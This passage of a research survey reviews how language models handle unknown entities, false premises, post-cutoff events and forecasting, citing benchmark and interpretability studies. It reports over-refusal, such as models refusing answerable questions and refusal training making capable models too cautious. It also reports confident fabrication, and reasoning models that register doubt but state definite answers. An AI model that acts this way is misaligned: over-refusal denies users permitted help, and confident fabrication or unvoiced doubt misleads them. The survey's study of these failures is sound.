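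"Do I Know This Entity?" (Ferrando et al., 2024) tested language models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The study used sparse autoencoders to break the models' internal activations into features. It scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active, minus the share of unknown names. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of name. In the smaller Gemma model, the "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the "known" feature responded to Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine".

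The researchers tested whether the features affect behaviour by changing their strength while the model answered. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about each type of name, and even refuse to talk about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, the player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

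The "unknown" feature seems to act through attention, which copies information from earlier tokens. Some parts of the network normally attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and the feature made them attend to it less.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure that it knew a name, and used the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No" as a rough measure of confidence. On average, the "Yes" logit was higher even for unknown names, and strengthening the "known" feature raised the difference slightly further. The model's activations therefore distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names much better than its answers did. This may explain why stated confidence is often too high even when a probe finds a useful signal.

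Apart from examples such as Wilson Brown, these tests used real names that the models failed on. When the model did not refuse, a separate feature predicted whether its answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.73, a modest result similar to those of many other signals on familiar trivia.

### A default refusal, and models that answer by default

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A pathway that leads to "I can't answer" is active by default, and features for known names suppress it. On this account, a model invents facts when these features suppress the pathway but the model doesn't know the answer.

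A model is most likely to invent an answer when it recognizes the name but doesn't know the fact. If a user asks who Beethoven's landlord was in a particular year, Beethoven's name suppresses the refusal, and the model names a landlord whether or not it ever read about one. An invented composer's name would not suppress the refusal. A model that declines to answer questions about invented names can therefore still make up details about famous people, and a test made only of invented names would miss this.

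Refusal is not the default in every model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions about real people, films and events to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly and refused 147. All the refusals concerned events after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. It refused none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. The model therefore seems to answer by default and to refuse when a question mentions a recent date. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5% of the questions about post-cutoff events that it did not answer correctly.

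The contrast with Gemma and Claude is less clear than it looks, because Jung and Gonen also tested Qwen3-1.7B, and it usually abstained on invented terms, explaining only 22.8% of a sample. That figure should have been much higher if the model answered unfamiliar questions by default. Kazei's results probably differ because of the questions. One of Kazei's obscure questions asks who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, and everything in it is familiar except the answer, as with Beethoven's landlord. Kazei also switched off the model's reasoning mode, which may have changed its behaviour.

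Token probabilities gave little warning of these errors. Qwen's geometric mean token probability was about 0.90 on right answers and 0.86 on wrong ones, and the two sets of values overlapped heavily. Refusals also had high token probabilities, because the model writes "As of my knowledge cutoff" as fluently as it writes a fact. An operator who uses token probabilities to measure confidence has to separate refusals from answers first, or a confident refusal will look like a confident answer about an invented drug.

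### What fine-tuning teaches a model to do with unfamiliar questions

Kazei thinks post-training determines whether a model answers or refuses by default. In one stage of Llama 3's training, Meta created refusals for questions the model answered confidently but wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. The HalluLens results also suggest that training has an effect. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, but it refused 20% of the real questions, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1, and accepted more of both kinds of invented name.

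Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the idea with controlled experiments on Llama 2 7B. They call a fine-tuning example unfamiliar if the pretrained model does badly on its question. The model cannot easily learn the answers to such questions from anything it already knows, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning which kind of response usually goes with them. This gives the best blind guess,

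*P*ᵤ = the distribution *P* that minimises Σ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, *s*ᵢ is the target response or reward for example *i*, and *L* is the training loss. The guess is the same for every question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would drift towards it as questions became less familiar.

They first fine-tuned two versions of a model on multiple-choice questions. In one, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were B half the time and C the other half. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 0.25 for each letter, and the second's approached 0.50 for B and for C. On a test with evenly spread answers, a confidence of 0.25 is well calibrated because it matches the accuracy of a guess, while a confidence of 0.50 is twice as high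 as it should be.

They then compared three versions trained on trivia:

- The version trained on the true answer to every question gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- The version trained to say "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions increasingly said so on unfamiliar test questions.
- The version that saw equally many "I don't know" answers, but attached to randomly chosen questions, refused about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

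The last result shows how training can cause over-refusal. A model learns to refuse the right questions only if the refusals in its training data are paired with questions it can't answer, and those questions differ from model to model. Refusals written for one model may therefore make a more capable one too cautious.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. In one setting, a right answer scored 2 points, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scored −3, so refusing could never beat guessing. In the other setting, "I don't know" scored 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3 on average, so a model in this second setting should refuse whenever *p* is below 0.6. The trained models increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions in the first setting and refused in the second.

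Kang and colleagues trained models to predict whether an answer is right, as a calibrator does. In one version, every answer to an unfamiliar training question was right, and in another, every such answer was wrong. On unfamiliar test questions, the predictions moved towards 1 in the first version and towards 0 in the second. A calibrator can thus give high or low confidence on unfamiliar questions depending on the labels of its unfamiliar training examples. Hein and colleagues, by contrast, proved that some classifiers grow more confident as inputs get farther from their training data.

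The evidence is limited because it comes from one model released in 2023, the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, and none of the names were invented. Bang and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024) as finding that teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning can encourage it to hallucinate. That fits Kang's account, in which training a model on an answer it had no way of knowing also teaches it to answer when it doesn't know.

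### A test that records confidence as well as refusal

None of the three benchmarks of invented names recorded a numerical confidence. The nearest figures come from other kinds of question. Alrajeh's models stated a mean confidence of 0.91 in legal citations they had made up, but those names appeared in the answers, not the questions. In ConfidenceBench, models usually stated about 25% on unknowable questions, but these concerned real things, offered four options and told the models that 25% meant a guess. Ferrando and colleagues measured yes-or-no logits, but for real names that small models did not know. These studies therefore provide little evidence on whether a current model's stated confidence falls close to 0 for a well-made invented name.

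An operator can measure it for a particular model and subject in five steps.

1. Collect about 200 rare real names of one type, such as minor botanists, with a fact about each. Make 200 invented names by recombining their parts, so that both sets have the same form. Avoid editing famous names, since models often notice misspellings. Search a large corpus and the web for each invented name with its description ("botanist"), and discard any that appear.
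2. Ask about every name in two ways. "Was there a botanist called X, and if so, where was X born?" leaves the botanist's existence open, while "Where was X born?" presumes it. Add some obscure questions about famous people, because a familiar name can suppress refusal.
3. Count both kinds of error. The first is the share of invented names for which the response supplies a birthplace, whatever warnings surround it. The second is the share of real names on which the model refuses although it knows the answer. To find out what it knows, ask again and tell it to guess. Read whole responses, because in Kazei's experiments many that opened with refusal phrases went on to give an answer.
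4. Ask for two probabilities, that the person existed and that the stated birthplace is right. If the model refuses, still record the probability that the person existed. When sampling ten answers, count refusals as a separate group. If seven of the ten refuse and the other three name different towns, the confidence in any one town is 0.1, not 0.7.
5. Calculate the mean confidence in birthplaces of invented people, which should be 0, and the AUROC for separating real names from invented ones by the probability of existence. Switch web search off for this test, or report the results with search separately.

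The table shows invented results for two models that can each answer 100 of the 200 real questions when told to guess.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names given a birthplace | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Known real answers refused | 80 of 100 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| AUROC, real against invented names | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A benchmark with only invented names would favour model A, which refuses most questions about real and invented botanists alike. Model B invents more birthplaces, but its confidence separates real botanists from invented ones much better, so an operator could remove many of the invented answers by rejecting those where the model gives the botanist a low probability of existing. With 200 names, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so detecting smaller differences between models requires more names. Generating new names for each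 test keeps them from appearing in the models' training data.

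## Questions that rest on a false premise or have no answer

A question can lack a right answer even when everything it names is real and famous. For example, "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" has no right answer, because he missed the tournament over his vaccination status. Any current model's training data includes a great deal about Djokovic and the tournament, so a signal that responds to unknown names would not flag the question.

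| Kind of question | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | In which round did Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | He did not play |
| No known answer | What did Julius Caesar eat on his tenth birthday? | Nobody knows |
| Missing information | My dog was prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should I give her? | Ask for the dog's weight |

The Djokovic question comes from *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) and the dog question from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The dog question would be answerable if the prompt gave the dog's weight, but no extra detail in the prompt would settle what Caesar ate. Whether a premise is true can also change over time. Vu and colleagues ask how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse, which would become an ordinary question if he remarried.

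### What the confidence refers to

Since Djokovic lost in no round, the correct confidence in every round is 0. A model's confidence may still be high because it refers to something else. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 that he played and, if he did, a probability of 0.60 that he lost in the quarter-final. Then

P(answer right) = P(premise holds) × P(answer right if the premise holds) = 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18.

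If the model states 60%, it has left out the first factor, the probability that he played at all. Token probabilities tend to leave it out too, because once the answer begins "He lost in the", the wording implies that he played, and the model divides its probability among the rounds.

The premise is either true or false, so a researcher can ask a model for the probability that it holds and calculate a Brier score and an AUROC, provided the test mixes true and false premises of the same form. A correction such as "he did not play" can also be right or wrong, so confidence in it is well defined. Users seem to want corrections. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) found in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* that people preferred replies that explained the failed assumption to the replies of existing question-answering systems.

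Caesar presumably ate something, so a guess about what he ate has some small probability of being right, but nobody can check it. ConfidenceBench could score its unknowable questions only because each had four options and an answer key. A model that answers the dog question with "100 mg" at 90% confidence has assumed a weight of 20 kg, and the 90% probably reflects its confidence in the multiplication. In both cases, it is useful to score the model's probability that the question can be answered as asked.

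### How often people ask such questions

Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, collected 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For 25% of the questions, annotators found that the most popular reply rejected something the question took for granted. Some of the false assumptions were explicit, such as that power plants store current. Others were easy to miss. Someone who asks how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking their hands assumes that the blocks are strong.

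Other counts are lower. An earlier team found false premises in 10% of questions from the same forum, but didn't count partial rejections. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false premises in about 13%. With so few questions, the true share could be from about 8% to 21%.

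Deciding whether a premise is false is hard for people too. Two people who searched the web without seeing the popular reply scored 70.9 on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to questions with and without false premises, and 85.1 when they could read it. A classifier given only the question scored 66.9. About 43% of the errors people made without the reply came from ambiguity or from disagreement over whether a small mistake was worth correcting. Some of the labels are therefore debatable, and a well-calibrated probability that the premise holds should often be far from both 0 and 1.

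Test questions written by language models also need checking for false premises. In *Reverse Question Answering* (2024), a Claude model wrote a question about how old the tortoise Jonathan was when he died in 2022, although he was still alive.

### Early tests

The (QA)² benchmark contains 602 questions based on common search queries, and half of the questions have questionable assumptions. The other half lets researchers check whether a model that rejects false premises also rejects true ones.

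On FreshQA, Vu and colleagues' test set, a model gets credit for a false-premise question only if it points out the false premise. In April 2023, T5 and PaLM models of all sizes got between 0% and 1.6% of these questions right. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got 26% to 43% right under strict marking, which rejects a response containing any false detail. Vu and colleagues infer that OpenAI had probably trained its models to handle such questions.

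### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets into a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It covers false premises, unknown answers, missing information, subjective questions and recent events. They created some of the questions by removing everything but the final question from mathematics and science problems. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declined, expressed doubt or pointed out the problem. A small language model judged the responses, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labelled.

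Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. The 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 performed almost equally.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. One was a DeepSeek R1 model built on Llama 3.3 70B, and the other was s1.1, built on Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on the mathematics and science questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. s1.1 often made up background that the questions left out.

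This result is compatible with LifeEval, in which reasoning models' confidence followed difficulty better than chat models' did. Every LifeEval question has an answer, so a model can tell from a failed attempt that a question is hard. An unanswerable problem may produce no obvious failure if the model fills in the missing number and continues. The evidence on reasoning comes from only two pairs of open models, and changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects.

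### An audit of an on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) recorded numerical confidence on false premises, which none of the tests above did. It tested Apple's on-device model of about three billion parameters, which app developers can use, on 110 questions with false premises, some about things that don't exist, and 150 answerable ones. The paper called a response a confident fabrication if it gave a substantive answer with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

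| Model | Confident fabrication on false premises (%) |
|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.7 |
| Ministral 3B | 7.3 |

The Apple model abstained on the other 30.9% of the false-premise questions, so every answer it gave came with a confidence of at least 80. It refused only 0.7% of the answerable questions, so it showed little caution there to make up for the false premises it accepted. On ordinary factual questions, its confidence averaged about 99 and its AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing. A threshold on stated confidence would therefore be useless for this model on either kind of question.

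The comparison with the other models is less certain, because they ran on remote servers and the Apple model had to answer in a fixed format. The software that marked the answers also looked for set phrases, so it could have missed a correction that was worded unusually.

Repeated sampling worked much better. Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and had the system abstain when they disagreed. On 76 false-premise questions, confident fabrication fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. Invented details apparently varied from sample to sample, as they often do when a model lacks a fact. But on 103 ordinary factual questions, the same rule rejected 20 of the model's 44 right answers along with 54 of its 59 wrong ones.

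### Why a model accepts a premise it could reject

The question "In which round did Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" takes for granted that he played, instead of asking whether he did. Linguists call this a presupposition. Listeners often accept a presupposition without comment to keep a conversation going, which linguists call accommodation. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses this idea to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Most questions that people write have true premises and receive direct answers, so a model trained to continue text would presumably learn to answer directly.

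Some evidence suggests that wording affects how models answer these questions. On PhantomBench, models explained invented things about twice as often as they said those things existed. In Vu and colleagues' tests, adding an instruction to check the premise before answering raised GPT-3.5's score on false-premise questions from 36.3% to 59.7%.

However, models seem able to reject false premises partly because they tend to reject any premise, true or false. Wang and colleagues extracted the assumptions from the questions and asked models directly whether each was true. The table gives the percentage of assumptions that models judged correctly without supporting documents, for questions about cancer and questions built from Wikidata facts.

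| Model | Cancer, false assumptions | Cancer, true assumptions | Wikidata, false assumptions | Wikidata, true assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.0 | 22.4 | 96.0 | 22.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 100 | 17.2 | 96.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.0 | 15.5 | 92.3 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 32.8 | 92.3 | 74.0 |

The three small models labeled nearly every assumption false. Gemini could tell true Wikidata assumptions from false ones fairly well, but on cancer it rejected two-thirds of the true assumptions along with 93% of the false ones. It would have scored 93% on a test containing only false cancer assumptions. But if 13% of the assumptions it checked were false, only about one in six of its rejections on cancer would be right.

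Models also answer questions after detecting a problem with them. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara (2026) found that models often answered patients' misconceived health questions even after detecting the faulty premise. Kirichenko and colleagues saw reasoning models express doubt while working and then give a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but don't say so. These models apparently hadn't learned to act on their doubts, and training is more likely to make them do so than the wording of the question.

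The effect of post-training on abstention depends on what developers reward. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a version after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved after training on example conversations and on people's preferences between responses. It fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If every training problem has an answer, declining never earns the reward, so guessing scores at least as well. This fits Kang and colleagues' experiments, in which models learned to refuse only when refusing scored better than a wrong answer.

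General training for helpfulness is a weaker explanation, since preference training made Tülu abstain more on most kinds of question. The exception was questions with missing information, where abstention dropped sharply after training on example conversations, perhaps because few of the examples lacked needed details.

### What premise checks cost

Asking a model to check premises makes it reject more false premises, but also more true ones. Vu and colleagues measured both effects in models that had search results in their prompts. The table gives accuracy under strict marking.

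| Model | False premise, no check (%) | False premise, with check (%) | Valid premise, no check (%) | Valid premise, with check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3 | 59.7 | 62.5 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 77.4 | 77.1 | 74.2 |

The check made GPT-3.5 much worse at answering ordinary questions. GPT-4's accuracy rose 6.4 points on questions with false premises and fell 2.9 points on questions with valid ones. Its overall accuracy would therefore rise only if more than about 31% of questions had false premises, which is a larger share than researchers found in any set of forum or chatbot questions.

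Wang and colleagues tested several newer methods on four benchmarks, including CREPE and (QA)², with models up to Gemini 3 Flash. Again, methods that did better on false premises generally did worse on true ones. When the researchers weighted the false-premise score by 13% and the true-premise score by 87%, asking the question directly was the best method. At those weights, a method has to gain nearly seven points on false premises to make up for each point it loses on true ones.

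The weighting treats both errors as equally serious, which may be wrong in medicine. An unnecessary correction wastes a patient's time, whereas confirming a false belief about cancer treatment could harm the patient. Laypeople's medical questions may also contain false premises more often. Doing nothing is not a good option in medicine, since GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 corrected at most 43% of the false assumptions in *Cancer-Myth* (2026), a set of 585 questions that language models generated and cancer specialists checked.

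Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). But precision depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. If half of all questions are unanswerable, 92% of its abstentions are appropriate, but if 13% are unanswerable, 64% of its abstentions are appropriate.

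### When the supplied text is at fault

A system that searches documents before answering faces a related problem, because a sound question may come with a text that can't support an answer. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started with questions that strong models answered correctly from a supplied text. They then used language models to introduce one of six defects into the question or text:

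- an ambiguity;
- a contradiction, such as two figures for the same revenue;
- a missing fact;
- a false premise, such as a company division that the text rules out;
- a mismatch in detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income;
- a request for an opinion when the text gives only facts.

Each defect came in three strengths. The model should still answer questions with the weakest version, which tests whether it is too cautious. It should refuse to answer the other two and name the defect.

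Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy on questions with a single text, 73.0%. On questions with several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, 47.4%. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the necessary refusals on the single-text questions but refused more than 60% of the answerable ones.

The benchmark defines a right response for every question, which may be a refusal, so it can score confidence even when no direct answer is right. The tested models gave maximum confidence in more than 73% of their responses, although their accuracy was between 40% and 69%. Refusals were better calibrated than answers, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.226 to 0.519 across models, compared with 0.406 to 0.580 for answers. A typical refusal was still far too confident.

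Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers from memory. The single-text questions come from a public set of search queries, so a model could know the answer even after the researchers damaged the text. The benchmark counts such an answer as a missed refusal. This is reasonable for a system that must rely on its documents, but it overstates how often a user would receive false information.

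Training changed refusal more than extra reasoning did. In the OLMo 2 family, preference training improved refusal accuracy at every model size and more than tripled it for the seven-billion-parameter model. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

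## Questions about events after the training cutoff

The right answer to "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" can change after a model's training cutoff. The model may then give the old answer with the confidence that was justified at the cutoff. If a question is about an event after the cutoff, such as the date of an actor's death, the training data doesn't contain the answer. A question about the future has no answer yet, so the best response is a probability.

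The usual confidence signals behave differently in each case.

| Case | Token probabilities and repeated samples | Stated confidence | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | High and in agreement, because the training data repeat the old answer | High, unless the model allows for the time since its cutoff | Today's date, and how often such facts change |
| Unseen event | Samples scatter if several answers are plausible | Low if the question shows a recent date | The date of the event |
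| Future event | Show which outcome the model favours, which may differ from how likely it is | A probability that researchers can score over many questions | Recent evidence |

A language model's training data don't contain the outcomes of events after its cutoff, whether or not those events have happened yet. Researchers can therefore test how well a model without web search forecasts by asking it about events that have happened since the cutoff, provided they know when its training data end.

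### Finding a model's real cutoff

Developers' stated cutoffs are not always a reliable guide to when a model's training data ends. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats all events before a model's release as past. Training data cannot run later than the release, so this keeps events the model was trained on out of the "future" set. But it also treats events between the cutoff and the release as familiar.

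In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated models' training cutoffs from their answers to questions about the news. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions, and selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week of news. The selected questions are about things that were hard to foresee, such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. Each model had to answer briefly or write that it didn't know. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two people (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

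The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and searched for sudden drops with an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). It divides a series into segments and picks the division that minimises

total cost of the segments + β × number of changepoints.

The error of a segment is typically the sum of squared differences between its scores and their mean, and the penalty β discourages needless splits. For example, the ten scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 have a mean of 1 and an error of 8 as one segment. Splitting them in the middle lowers the total error to 1.6. No further single split lowers it by more than 0.14, so with a penalty of 1 the algorithm reports one changepoint.

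| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model states | Last changepoint | Refusals after it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Jun 2024 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Dec 2024 | 95 |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Jan 2025 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | May 2024 | 46 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32 |
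| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13 |

The last changepoint is often within a few months of the developer's stated cutoff, but for GPT-OSS 120B it is ten months earlier. The cutoff dates that models give when asked are less accurate, and for five of these seven models they are at least seven months earlier than the developer's.

Many models also have an earlier changepoint. Claude Sonnet 4's is in February 2023, where its mean score drops from 1.25 to 0.93. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may mark separate phases of training. But 11 models from nine developers have their first changepoint in the same two weeks of February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies ended a training phase at the same time. A change in question difficulty, or thinner coverage of later events in the web text they all use, would better explain the coincidence.

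*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on over 23,000 questions written from sources cited on Wikipedia's year-in-review pages for 22 countries and the world. Accuracy was fairly stable on events from 2015 to 2022. On events from 2023 to 2025 it fell, and most models refused to answer much more often. GPT-4.1 led GPT-4o by 14 points on the whole set but by only 2 points on events before 2023, so most of its lead came from newer data.

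The mix of countries also varies by period. Questions about Mexico make up 23% of the set for 2018 to 2020 but 3% for 2023 to 2025, and accuracy for some countries was as much as 41 points lower than for the United States. The fall in accuracy after 2022 is probably too general to result from the changing mix, but its size depends partly on which countries the questions are about.

### Why refusal is weak evidence of self-knowledge

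A model that refuses 99% of questions about events after its training cutoff may have learned from example refusals to decline any question with a recent date, rather than to recognise what it doesn't know.

GPT-OSS 120B gives its cutoff as September 2021 but refused only 5.9% of the questions about events between 2021 and September 2023, so its refusals evidently don't follow its stated cutoff. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model in the TiEBe tests, made the opposite error and often refused questions about events before its cutoff.

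Pęzik and colleagues also compared Mistral Small 3.2 with a Polish model built from it by further pretraining and post-training. Mistral Small 3.2 attempted only 15 questions about events in 2025, got them all wrong, and refused nearly all the rest. The Polish model refused less often. Of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, it got the top score on 7.9%, mostly through guesses or marking errors, and 0 on 81.4%. The extra pretraining can't have made those events familiar, so the difference in refusals probably came from how each developer trained the model to respond.

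The same explanation fits Kazei's small Qwen model, which seemed to refuse when a question named a recent date. A researcher could test this explanation on another model by asking each question with and without its date, and by asking about some old events with a false recent date. If the refusals depend on the date rather than the event, they reflect a learned rule.

Such a rule is still useful, but it doesn't cover questions without a date. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and replies that he is still alive as of 2025. Foreman died in March 2025. The reply was true when the training data ended, and the model grading the answers might have accepted it.

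### Facts that have changed

Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers requires action. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. The model relied on older, less protective American standards and expressed no uncertainty.

Calibration can deteriorate after the cutoff even if the model and the questions stay the same. Suppose a model answers questions about who holds various public offices with 0.90 confidence, and 90% of its answers are right on the cutoff date. If a quarter of these offices change hands each year, about 65% of the right answers will still be right after 18 months, which lowers accuracy to about 0.58. Confidence stays at 0.90, so overconfidence rises from 0 to 0.32.

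Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on visibly distorted photographs, so the shift showed in the input. A question about a fact that has changed since the training cutoff reads the same as it did before, so no signal computed from the question alone can detect the change. To judge whether its answer may be out of date, the model needs today's date and a rough estimate of how quickly such facts change.

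Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, trained versions of T5, an early language model, on news from 2010 to 2018, one with the year in front of each text and one without. Neither could predict facts that changed after 2018. But as the researchers moved the year in the question from 2019 towards 2029, the version trained with dates lost confidence in its 2018 answer fastest for facts that had several answers between 2010 and 2020.

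They also wrote 86 questions about future locations and restricted the answers to a fixed list of cities or countries to calculate the entropy of the model's answers. Some locations change often (the NBA All-Star Game), some rarely (an athlete's city) and some never (the Space Needle). A T5 model without the news training had the same low entropy on all three kinds, however distant the year. Both news-trained versions were most uncertain about the locations that change often and least about the fixed ones. The question set is small, and the models are tiny by present standards, but the experiment shows that confidence can track how quickly a fact goes out of date.

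Whether repeated samples agree depends on when the fact changed. If a footballer moved clubs several times before the cutoff, the training data contain several answers, and Dhingra and colleagues argue that the model may then give low confidence to each. If a prime minister lost office a month after the cutoff, the data contain only one recent answer. Comparing samples might therefore reveal the model's uncertainty about the footballer's club but not that its answer about the prime minister is out of date.

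FreshQA, a 2023 test set from Vu and colleagues, sorts questions by whether their answers never change, change over several years, or change within about a year. Models of all sizes at the time did badly on the fast-changing questions, but the researchers scored only the models' answers, not their confidence.

There is little evidence on current models. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) categorized 3,511 answers from each of six open models. For Llama 2, which has the earliest cutoff of the six, it labelled 190 answers as stale recall (outdated) and 864 as confabulation (invented). For Qwen 2.5, whose cutoff is almost two years later, the counts were 18 and 226. Because invented answers outnumber outdated ones, a detector could score well on all errors together while missing the outdated ones. Any estimate of how well a signal detects outdated answers from Qwen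 2.5 is also very uncertain, because there are only 18 examples.

Other recent studies leave such questions out. *Shared Doubt* (2026) used a language model to remove questions like the one about Japan's prime minister from its test set, because the reference answers might no longer be right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excluded claims whose truth changes over time. This makes marking reliable, but the resulting calibration figures cover only facts that don't change. A system that answers questions about prices, laws or officeholders will probably be more overconfident than these figures suggest.

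### Forecasting from the question alone

A question about the future is in one respect a fairer test, because the model cannot have memorised the answer. Researchers can compare the model's stated probability with what happens.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) is the fullest recent test of forecasting without search. It uses 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, covering nine subjects from sport to geopolitics. The study gave six models only the question and asked each for a probability. Half the events resolved by the end of 2024 and half on or after 30 June 2025, a gap meant to separate familiar events from new ones.

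The baseline forecast for every question was the share of questions in the same period that resolved yes. Its Brier score for the later period was about 0.216, so one of the two outcomes occurred about 68% of the time. The last column gives Brier skill against that baseline.

| Model | Brier score, events to end of 2024 | Brier score, events from mid-2025 | Brier skill, events from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
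| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 | −0.08 |

The Claude models beat the baseline by a small but statistically significant margin. The larger Qwen model was not clearly different from the baseline, and the smaller one did worse. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions.

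Every model scored better on the later events, which is surprising if the training data contained the outcomes of the earlier ones. Much of the difference comes from the questions themselves. Li and colleagues split Opus's Brier score into its three components.

| Component | Events to end of 2024 | Events from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
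| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus's Brier score improved by 0.014 in the later period. A fall of 0.018 in the uncertainty term, which depends only on how evenly the outcomes were split, more than accounts for this. Opus was better calibrated on the later events (reliability) but worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones (resolution), and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Its Brier skill was 0.11 in the earlier period and 0.10 in the later one. The 95% intervals for reliability and resolution overlap between the periods, so neither change is certain.

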